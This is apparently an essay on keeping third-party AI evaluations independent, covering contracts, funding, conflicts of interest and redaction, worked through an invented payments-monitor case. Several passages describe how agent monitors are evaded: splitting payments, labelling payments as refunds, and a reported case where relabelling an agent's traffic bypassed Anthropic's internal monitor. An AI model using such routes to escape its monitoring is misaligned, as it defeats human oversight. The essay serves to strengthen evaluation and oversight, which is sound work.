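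Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI developers' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Under their proposed safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws, and would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

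Attackers might pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve the accounts, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. They prefer either arrangement to the companies' own access programmes, because a company can favour researchers who share its values.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, but adoption was slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that none of the seven developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection, although some companies paid researchers who found security flaws.

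The proposal covers developers' models, not commercial safety products, but a guardrail vendor could make the same two promises in its terms of service. Those promises would make it safer for an evaluator to test a purchased copy and publish the results, but the evaluator would still need the vendor's agreement to see internal logs or detection rules.

### When access is worth some client rights

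A joint evaluation makes sense when the evaluator cannot answer its question without the vendor's help. Oldmere can test a purchased copy of Tarnwick's monitor and find that it catches only 22% of split payments. But it probably needs Tarnwick's help to learn whether the rules or the alarm threshold is at fault. If a purchased copy would answer the question, Oldmere gains little by accepting limits on what it may publish.

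The contract should specify the access Tarnwick will provide, so that Oldmere does not give up rights for a vague promise of cooperation. In exchange, Tarnwick can have a configuration check, a fixed review period, correction of proven errors and a narrow right to remove sensitive material it supplied.

A full veto can be acceptable when the vendor only wants to find and fix weaknesses, as long as neither the vendor nor the evaluator cites the test publicly. AMTSO similarly counts a test as public if either the tester or the vendor intends to refer to it publicly. If Tarnwick wants to be able to advertise a good score, Oldmere should be free to publish the results even if they are bad.

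Oldmere should also keep the right to buy the monitor later, test it and publish the results. CrowdStrike argued that its private contract ruled out a public test, and a clause stating this right would prevent Tarnwick from arguing the same. If the monitor is already on sale, Oldmere can do better by buying a copy and publishing a test of it before negotiating with Tarnwick. Buyers will then already have the 22% figure if the talks fail or Tarnwick later withdraws.

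## Settling payment and future access before the work begins

Suppose Tarnwick accepts all these terms and signs a contract with no veto. Oldmere may still soften its report because it is waiting for part of its fee or hopes to test Tarnwick's next release. Tarnwick does not have to ask for this, and readers will see no removed passage or missing report. The parties should therefore settle payment and later work before testing starts, while neither knows the result.

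### How a client can influence findings without a veto

A client that pays only when it accepts the report can withhold payment until it likes the wording. Payment in advance prevents this, but the evaluator may still want repeat business. Suppose, with invented figures, that Oldmere makes a profit of $15,000 on each test and hopes for three more contracts from Tarnwick. If a harsh report cuts the chance of winning each contract from 80% to 30%, Oldmere loses $22,500 in expected profit, which is more than it earns on the present job.

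Free computing credits can have a similar effect. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, but treats provider credits as only partly under the evaluator's control because the provider may withdraw them. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, in its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company stopped supplying them, it could disrupt METR's other work as well as the company's own evaluation.

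The chance of being invited back matters most when the evaluator has no other access to the product. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Oldmere depends less on being invited back, because it could still buy Tarnwick's next release and test it, though in less depth.

A job offer influences an individual employee, so it will not appear in the evaluator's accounts. The employee who decides how hard to attack the monitor may be hoping to work for Tarnwick next year.

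### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

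Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff repeated a random fifth of the readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. So at least half of all the plants exceeded the limit but had audits reporting that they met it. The plants got these favorable reports without any right to edit or block them.

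Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

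The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A contract that copies only the central payment may not achieve the full 80%.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. Tarnwick can pay the whole fee to an escrow agent, a neutral party that holds money until agreed conditions are met, and the agent can pay Oldmere regardless of the result.

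Random assignment is harder because it needs several evaluators who can do the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with frontier companies' staff and contractors. Guardrail vendors have a wider choice because security-testing labs have entered that market. Tarnwick and a large customer could agree on a list of three or four labs and pick one at random.

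Unlike Gujarat's plants, Tarnwick can refuse an audit, and the vendors with the most to gain from a lenient evaluator are the most likely to refuse a randomly assigned one. A bank or insurer can partly make up for this by insisting on the test.

Back-checks can catch an evaluator that invents results. Suppose Oldmere wanted to please Tarnwick and reported that the monitor caught 50% of split payments instead of the true 22%. If a second lab reran 100 of the 500 cases, the monitor would flag about 22, and chance would rarely move that number by more than eight. The second lab would need the same monitor version and settings, so the contract should require Tarnwick to preserve both.

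An AI evaluator can usually inflate a product's score without fabricating results, by choosing easy attacks or giving up on a promising one after an afternoon. A second lab that reruns those attacks will reproduce the inflated score, so it should also write some of its own in the same categories. Two honest labs may then get different scores, because agent monitors, unlike chimney smoke, have no agreed method of measurement.

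For the same reason, the accuracy bonus is unsuitable. Oldmere might find a clever attack that the second lab missed, and a bonus for agreeing with that lab would penalise it. The designers of verification organisations propose paying at milestones instead, such as delivery of the evidence and delivery of the final report. They also warn against paying more for each failure found, because that would give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate.

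The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to repeat with AI safety products. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, while a vendor whose product scores badly usually risks only losing customers.

### What the current rules require

The main standard for outside AI evaluations is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the network, dates the standard to 4 December 2025 on its *Governance* page. AEF-1 covers access, methods, redaction and conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and a checklist covers particular kinds. People who own shares directly in the company, or whose immediate family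 does, should stand aside.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September with more than 100 signatories, is stricter in some respects. It says frontier companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations they embed, and it rules out any reward that depends on the findings. It also calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still be paid after an unflattering result.

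The letter concerns frontier developers, but its limit on other business would work equally well in a safety vendor's contract. If Oldmere also sold Tarnwick advice on improving the monitor, a bad score would put that work at risk, and a good score might make Oldmere's advice look good.

Evaluators disagree about whether to take a client's money. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover its costs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that, for now, whoever commissions the work should generally provide it.

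| Source | Money from the company under test | Conflicts among staff |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Must not give the company financial control | Disclosure, with recusal for direct shareholdings |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | No reward tied to findings, no other significant business | Disclosure and steps to reduce them |
| METR | No payment, but free tokens | Reduced where possible, otherwise disclosed |
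| SecureBio | Costs only, in some engagements, and disclosed | Disclosed |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fee, but no separate grants or investments | Recusal for financial interests |

METR's policy gives the strongest protection against pressure over fees, but few evaluators of commercial products could copy it. Donors who pay to study catastrophic risks have less reason to pay for a test that helps Tarnwick sell a payments monitor. SecureBio's approach is more practical. An evaluator that only recovers its costs has no profit to lose on the next contract, although it may still need the work to keep its staff employed.

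Disclosure lets readers discount a report but doesn't change the evaluator's incentives. It would also tell readers more if it included the client's share of the evaluator's income. The same fee may be 3% of one evaluator's income and 60% of another's, but losing the client could threaten only the second evaluator's survival. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

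### Bak-Coleman's objections

Evaluators' backers and social ties have also drawn criticism. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

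In November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the donors. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of one forum member had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic funder. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test, which is whether a full account of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment", and suggests that few people would trust a pollution watchdog if oil investors funded it this way.

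Bak-Coleman expected critics to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Both steps would reduce the personal gain from a favourable report, but they don't answer Bak-Coleman's main objection, which is about appearances. However, the post only maps connections and does not identify a donor who changed a finding. METR's ban on donations from frontier companies' employees addresses part of the problem, though its description of the ban does not mention outside investors.

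People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This prompted a second post in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The clauses it quotes support some of these criticisms better than others.

The checklist's employment question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman is right that this doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. In one of the examples, an evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No".

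However, the post goes too far in concluding that such an evaluator could stay silent and still meet the standard. Section 2.4 also requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which plainly covers job talks with the client. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosures section of METR's report, so the general duty seems to have prompted a disclosure that the checklist didn't require. A better checklist would ask about the past few years. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

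Section 2.2 bars control by the company under test but does not mention control by its competitors. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025 and OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not disqualify Goodfire. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control. The open letter goes further than AEF-1 by objecting to ownership or governance by frontier companies in general.

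This gap could matter more for safety products, because an evaluator may sell one itself. Apollo Research's website, for instance, promotes monitoring and a product called Watcher. A vendor may reasonably fear an unfair test from a rival, so the contract should require the evaluator to list its own products before work begins.

The objection about future access is the strongest. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that anything less than a glowing report will end the invitations, and argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* supports the point, since it describes AEF-1 as covering whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions, not whether the evaluator can keep working afterwards. The letter's call for protection against retaliation partly answers the objection, but it specifies protection from lawsuits and loss of funding and does not promise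 another invitation.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a test of Tarnwick's monitor, a donor's shares in a frontier developer matter only if the developer sells a competing monitor, owns part of Tarnwick or could otherwise gain from the score. An evaluator of safety products should therefore ask its large donors about holdings in the client and its competitors. Readers would learn little from a list of everything those donors own.

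### Pooled funds, outside assignment and advance fees

Several proposals would have someone other than the client choose and pay the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives the most detailed version. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could challenge an assignment by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick the replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, so it would not need to see the findings.

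This is close to the Gujarat arrangement, and the experiment supports it better than some of the precedents the paper lists do. In the United States, public companies pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer parallel, because it can appoint a reviewer whom the regulated firm must pay.

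A fund also needs a lasting source of income. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board depends on further payments from Meta to continue. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, avoids relying on a single funder by taking money from both the US government and the motor industry. It also keeps its sponsors apart from the committees that judge the research.

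The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, paid for by companies that opt in. An opt-in scheme is easier to start than a compulsory one, but companies that expect bad results can stay out. The scheme would work better if it published its members' names, so that buyers could ask other companies why they had not joined.

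No such fund exists for safety products, and small vendors may struggle to pay for one. A sliding scale of fees would help, as in the International Accord, a factory safety agreement whose costs clothing brands share. Until a fund exists, the vendor could pay while a large buyer, an insurer or a trade body chooses the evaluator. The party that chooses should not depend on the vendor either, because a trade body run by guardrail vendors might prefer lenient evaluators as much as its members do.

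Any two parties can already agree to payment in advance, which prevents the client from punishing a bad result by withholding the fee. This creates a smaller problem, because an evaluator that has already been paid may do careless work. Holding the fee in escrow and releasing it at dated milestones deals with both problems. Each release should depend on whether Oldmere followed the test plan and delivered the evidence, and an outsider, not Tarnwick, should settle any dispute about that.

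Future access needs its own terms. Tarnwick could commit at the start to three tests over two years and put the money for all of them in escrow, with no right to cancel because of a result. Oldmere could then report honestly on the first test without risking the second and third, although the pressure to please Tarnwick would return as the last one approached. Any free credits should arrive as a fixed amount before testing begins and last long enough for a retest.

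Oldmere can require its staff to immediately disclose any approach from Tarnwick about a job, and to leave the evaluation if they want to pursue it. The rule should apply until the report is published, since an employee who has finished testing may still be writing the conclusions.

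## Limiting what the client may remove

Even if Tarnwick pays in advance and promises Oldmere more work, it can still hide a bad result from readers if the contract lets it delete parts of the report. A redaction clause has to protect sensitive material without letting Tarnwick remove the 22% figure. Universities have drafted such clauses for decades because companies that fund research on their own products want to protect their secrets before the results are published.

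### Delay and deletion in university contracts

The University of California's 1989 guidelines let sponsors delay a paper briefly but not veto it. A sponsor had at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if a patent application was planned, according to Rennie (1997) in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*. The extra time exists because publishing an invention before filing can forfeit the patent. Once the application is filed, the paper can appear with its findings intact. A power to block publication has no such end point, since a sponsor that dislikes a result will probably still dislike it a year later.

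Rennie cites a 1994 survey of joint university-industry research centres by Cohen, Florida and Goe, in which 35% of signed agreements let the sponsor delete information from publications, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both. So 58% of the agreements gave the sponsor at least one of these rights. The survey is old and doesn't measure how often sponsors used them. Some of the deletion rights may have covered only trade secrets.

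In a survey by Blumenthal and colleagues, which Rennie also cites, almost 20% of 2,100 life scientists had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those gave slowing the spread of "undesired results" as a reason. That is about one in twenty of all the scientists surveyed, although it is unclear whether they or their sponsors wanted the delay.

### The Dong case

A dispute over Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid drug levothyroxine that dominated a market worth $600 million a year, showed the harm a consent clause can do. Its maker, Flint Laboratories, hired Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three other preparations. Dong had earlier published a letter that favoured Synthroid and one other brand over generic versions, and both sides expected Synthroid to win. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, noted in a letter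 about the case that their May 1988 contract fixed the study's design and statistical methods. The contract also made Dong's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released" without Flint's consent.

By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four preparations were equivalent. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and statistical methods that it had agreed to. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Boots also alleged breaches of research ethics, but did not respond when the university asked for specifics.

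*JAMA* accepted Dong's paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before. A university lawyer had once told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer advised her to withdraw the paper and said the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. In March BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. In July company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, without crediting the researchers, and reached the opposite conclusion.

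The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll that it had misbranded Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll dropped its objection to publication later that month, and *JAMA* printed the paper in April 1997, about seven years late by Rennie's count. Dong's team estimated that consumers would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were generic, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1997). That August Knoll agreed to pay Synthroid users $135 million in a settlement (Grace, 1997, *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users*).

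Knoll never accepted Dong's conclusions, and some of its criticisms may have deserved an answer. The FDA's record of a discussion with the company includes the complaint that the researchers had not controlled for when patients ate. But Knoll could have made that criticism in a published reply, without a veto.

Dong had assumed that the clause was routine, and university lawyers had reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication. A client's record of not using its veto is weak protection because it may come from studies whose results the client liked. Tarnwick could truthfully say that it has never blocked a report if Oldmere's is the first unfavorable one.

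The clause also broke the university's rules against such restrictions, but UCSF concluded that the signed contract took precedence. An evaluator could make the same mistake by announcing that it follows AEF-1 and then signing a client's standard terms. Oldmere should write its publication rules into the contract and state that they override any conflicting confidentiality clause. Someone other than the lead researcher should check the contract's final text. The University of California had no general requirement for central review of such contracts until 1993.

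Boots and then Knoll had all of Dong's data, and the company published its own article while the researchers could not publish theirs. If Tarnwick is to receive Oldmere's raw results, the contract should also stop it from publishing its own version before Oldmere's report appears.

### Which material qualifies

Evaluators and AI developers have proposed several lists of what a client may remove. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published its rules for applying the standard. It withholds only protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm, and it gives developers no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". Charnock and colleagues liken their narrow redaction right to four categories that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed. The table compares these rules with the open letter on embedded evaluators.

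| Source | What may be removed | Protection for unfavourable findings |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | Hazardous information and protected intellectual property | Developers may not redact to hide them |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Material whose release would harm critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety | Evaluator keeps full editorial control |
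| Amodei's proposal | Security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material | Not removable simply because they are unfavourable |
| Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Same limit, and evaluator keeps editorial control |

"Commercially sensitive" is the riskiest category in the table for a safety product. Tarnwick could say that almost any bad score is commercially sensitive, since competitors would quote it to customers. "Intellectual property" is safer because it covers what Tarnwick has made, such as its detection rules, but not a score that Oldmere measured. SecureBio's own policy is slightly loose because it lets developers identify "confidential business information" for redaction, a broader phrase than the "protected intellectual property" in its rule on withholding material. A contract should use one definition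 throughout.

The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable depends on the client's motive, which is hard to prove. Tarnwick may want to delete the split-payment test both to protect security and to avoid embarrassment, and would mention only the first reason. A list of protected content is easier to enforce. It could bar Tarnwick from ever removing a score, the number of cases behind it, the product version or Oldmere's conclusion. If a sentence contains both a score and a secret, Oldmere would rewrite it to keep the score.

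Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers another way to choose what to protect. It proposes building assessments of frontier developers around specific safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. If Tarnwick claims that its monitor catches 90% of forbidden payments, the contract could guarantee that readers will learn whether that claim held. Tarnwick could still remove supporting detail, as long as the answer stayed clear. Because a vendor may choose an easy claim, Oldmere should be able to add its own.

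Broad redaction clauses are still in use. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit research group, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, Charnock and colleagues report. The agreement guaranteed disclosure of what the investigators examined, but not their findings, though they did publish a detailed report. For a product test, the guaranteed disclosures should include the results.

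### Who decides, and what reasons the client must give

If the client made these decisions, even a short list of permitted removals would not limit what it could remove. But an evaluator that decides alone may reveal a secret by accident, because it does not always know what competitors could learn from a diagram or a log. Tarnwick should therefore propose removals, Oldmere should decide on them, and an outside referee should settle the few cases they cannot agree on.

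Oldmere can decide more fairly if it uses a test somebody else wrote. SecureBio judges whether biological information is hazardous by checking it against an existing set of requests that models should refuse, consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. Security products have no equally clear list, but the parties could agree on examples before the work starts, such as working attack code as removable and the name of an attack category as publishable.

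Each request should state the exact words to remove, the category they fall under, the harm that publishing them would cause, and why a smaller removal would not be enough. Boots's unspecified ethics allegations would have failed this test. A written reason makes it harder for Tarnwick to change its argument after Oldmere has answered it, and gives the referee something definite to judge.

Redaction should stay separate from factual correction, because an argument about accuracy can easily become an argument about the conclusion. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses clinical AI products, lets an applicant check a draft for factual errors about the system, its version, its configuration and the test conditions. The applicant cannot use this check to change the evaluation criteria, which the assessors set beforehand. Under such a rule, Tarnwick could point out that Oldmere had tested version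 4.1, not 4.2, but it could not demand a more generous definition of a caught payment.

If the parties still disagree about a conclusion, Oldmere can print Tarnwick's objection beside it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements this way.

### Deadlines, silence and disputes

The most important choice about timing is what happens if the client does nothing. Under Dong's contract, Boots could block the paper by never consenting. Under a notice-and-comment clause, the evaluator may publish once the deadline passes, so a client that wants something removed must ask before then.

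Oldmere should remove employees' names and working attack code even if Tarnwick misses the deadline for objecting. Publishing either can harm people who never saw the draft and so had no chance to object.

The University of California's 30 days would be generous for a software test, since Tarnwick might release a new version in that time. METR's one-week courtesy draft and SecureIQLab's two-week dispute period are closer to what a product evaluation needs. A vendor with a small legal team may reasonably want two weeks. The contract should also limit the number of rounds. Dong made many changes to satisfy Boots, and each new draft gave the company another chance to object. If Oldmere revises its report, Tarnwick should get a few extra days to review only the new passages.

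Tarnwick's plan to patent an invention can justify a further delay only if Oldmere's report would disclose that invention. Most reports on product tests will not, because they describe what the product did, not how it works. The contract can require Tarnwick to name the invention and the passage that discloses it, and can end the delay on the day Tarnwick files its patent application.

Courts are a poor place to settle these disputes. UCSF could have asked a judge to rule on whether the consent clause was reasonable, but the plan was dropped because the researchers expected a long legal fight and feared having to defend themselves alone if they published. Rennie thought Boots would probably not have sued if the university had stood behind the researchers. No court tested the clause, so it is unknown whether a judge would have enforced it.

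A referee whom both parties choose before testing starts could settle disputes over removals in days. The referee should know enough about security to recognise a dangerous detail and promise to keep the draft secret. The referee would decide only whether a passage falls within an agreed category and whether a smaller removal would protect the same interest. Tarnwick should put the referee's fee into escrow at the start, since a large vendor could otherwise wear down a small evaluator by disputing every page.

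Oldmere should be free to publish everything not in dispute while the referee decides. If the referee misses the deadline, whether Oldmere can publish the disputed material should depend on what it is. Oldmere can release a score, because Tarnwick can answer it in public. It should withhold attack instructions until the referee decides, because nobody can recall them after publication.

Oldmere also needs protection from a lawsuit once it has followed these steps. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual promise that covers testing within the agreed scope and reporting through the agreed process. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum likewise asks frontier companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements. Without such a limit, Tarnwick could lose the argument over a redaction and then sue Oldmere for revealing the same passage.

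### When the bad result is itself a security detail

Publishing the 22% while withholding the instructions works for split payments, because a thief still has to discover how to split them. Some findings cannot be published without revealing the method. Suppose Oldmere also learns that Tarnwick's monitor ignores any payment that the agent labels as a refund, and that it caught none of 100 such payments. Anyone who read that finding would know how to steal money from Tarnwick's customers.

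METR found a similar flaw in Anthropic's internal monitoring, part of which covered only traffic that it identified as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, so it bypassed the monitor entirely. METR described the flaw in a public report, and an outsider would have needed access to Anthropic's systems to exploit it. But attackers may be able to exploit a flaw in a commercial monitor at every customer that has installed the product.

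Delay suits this kind of finding best, provided that the vendor can fix the flaw. METR identified another bug, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Tarnwick may need longer because its customers must install the update before they are safe. The University of California's total limit of 90 days could be a starting point for the longest permitted delay, although it had a different purpose there. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report on embedded assessments at least quarterly, so a 90-day delay could hold back a finding from such an assessment until the next report was due.

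The delay needs a fixed end date because Tarnwick might never repair the flaw, or might call the repair incomplete whenever the deadline approached. The delay should also be visible to buyers, since one who signs a three-year contract in the second month gains little from learning about the flaw in the fourth. Boots was sold to BASF two months after Dong withdrew her paper, which shows how much can depend on timing, although we cannot know what BASF would have paid with the results in print. Tarnwick should therefore not be allowed to advertise the favourable parts of the evaluation while it is holding back the unfavourable one.

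Aggregation, which means reporting a combined figure in place of separate ones, protects the secret but can also hide the finding. Across Oldmere's new test set and the split payments, the monitor caught 415 of 1,000 harmful actions, or 42%. Adding the 100 refund payments lowers the figure to 38%. A reader would see that the monitor did slightly worse, but not that one simple trick defeats it every time.

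SecureBio reports overall summary statistics for a different reason, to stop developers from tuning their models to particular tasks. That aim does not require merging different kinds of attack. Oldmere can give each category its own figure and leave one category unnamed for a while. It would then report that the monitor caught none of 100 attempts in a category to be named by a specified date. Oldmere should also specify what kind of attacker the test imitated. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points out that some evaluations represent typical users and others malicious or highly skilled ones, and a complete failure against a careless user is much more alarming than one against an expert.

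Tarnwick could object that thieves could learn from even this statement that a hole exists, and be encouraged to look for it. That is a real risk, especially for a product that anyone can buy and probe. But the same objection applies to every poor score for a security product, so if Oldmere accepted it, the security category would cover exactly the findings that the contract is meant to protect. The objection justifies a short delay for the figure only when the monitor is so simple that the unnamed category would be easy to guess.

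Under restricted readership, only people who need the full finding receive it. Tarnwick's existing customers have the strongest claim to it, because they are losing protection now and can respond by requiring a person to approve every refund. An insurer or a government security agency might also receive it. For especially serious or unresolved problems at frontier developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest sending a largely unredacted report to a government body.

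A secret is hard to keep among so many readers. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, uses codenames for unreleased models and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see those models' outputs. It also puts new staff through mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. A small evaluator can copy some of these habits, but it cannot impose them on 300 banks. The more people receive the warning, the more it should focus on what customers can do and the less it should explain the attack. A restricted warning also doesn't reach buyers who have not yet chosen a product, so it cannot replace the public report.

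For the refund flaw, Oldmere can combine the three methods. It would tell Tarnwick immediately and publish the rest of the report on time, listing the zero under an unnamed category. Existing customers would get a warning and a temporary precaution. Oldmere would name the category after customers had time to install the repair, or on the last permitted date if Tarnwick had not produced one.

The contract should also let Oldmere warn people earlier if the danger becomes urgent, for example if thieves begin to use the flaw. Nancy Olivieri, a doctor who was testing a drug for patients with too much iron in their bodies, had no such clear permission. She worried that the drug was ineffective and possibly dangerous, but she had signed a confidentiality agreement with its makers. She presented her results at a medical meeting even though the makers had tried to stop her, and Rennie reported in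 1997 that she still feared a lawsuit.

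## Telling readers what was removed

After Oldmere and Tarnwick settle what to remove, buyers must decide how much to trust what is left. A finished report can look similar whether the client took out one employee's name or an entire test. A redaction summary statement with enough detail lets readers tell the difference. METR has attached such statements to several reports on frontier developers, and some are far more informative than others.

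### What a useful statement contains

Oldmere could write that it had "omitted some confidential material at the client's request", but readers would learn very little from that. They need to know whether the client removed anything, what kind of material it was, who made the decision and whether the conclusions depend on it. For the Tarnwick report, with invented details, a better statement might read:

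> Tarnwick could request the removal of personal data, customers' confidential data and working attack methods. Oldmere accepted six of its seven requests and refused one that would have deleted the split-payment score. Oldmere removed employees' names in customer logs (five passages) and instructions for splitting a payment (one passage). Its conclusions do not depend on this material, but readers cannot repeat the split-payment test without it.

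Tarnwick would probably prefer to keep the refused request private. If the company expects such requests to be published, it has a reason not to ask for removals it cannot defend.

The statement also separates whether a conclusion is sound from whether readers can check it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a staff survey with too few participants, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A note saying only that METR agreed would have led readers to assume wrongly that Anthropic's report proved its case.

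Some evidence is never redacted because it never enters a draft. In an updated version of the same review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. Oldmere should therefore list in its statement any evidence it used but agreed from the start not to print, and any records Tarnwick refused to show it.

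Small removals can also add up. Suppose a reader thinks Tarnwick's monitor is as likely to be good as poor, and the draft contains five independent pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds that it is poor by 1.5. Together they raise the chance that it is poor to 88%. Removing any one of them lowers the chance only to 84%, so Oldmere could honestly call each removal unimportant. But if Tarnwick removes all five, the chance goes back to 50%. Oldmere should therefore judge the combined effect of the removals.

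The contract has to let Oldmere publish the statement without Tarnwick's approval. It should also require a statement even when Tarnwick removes nothing. Otherwise a reader who finds no statement cannot tell whether the report is complete or the contract barred Oldmere from mentioning what was removed.

### How METR's terms changed

METR ran its early pilots with AI developers under non-disclosure agreements, and said at the time that it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some of its agreements also required it to submit reports to the company for review and approval.

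METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 past evaluations, the earliest of which covered GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It labels 12 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. Readers can see from these labels which reports a company had a chance to influence, but not whether it did.

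METR gave more detail about the redactions in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, listed them in an online reply to a reader. They included details and wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight. The reply is a good answer about METR's own conclusions, but it is less complete for a specialist, who might have read the longer extracts differently.

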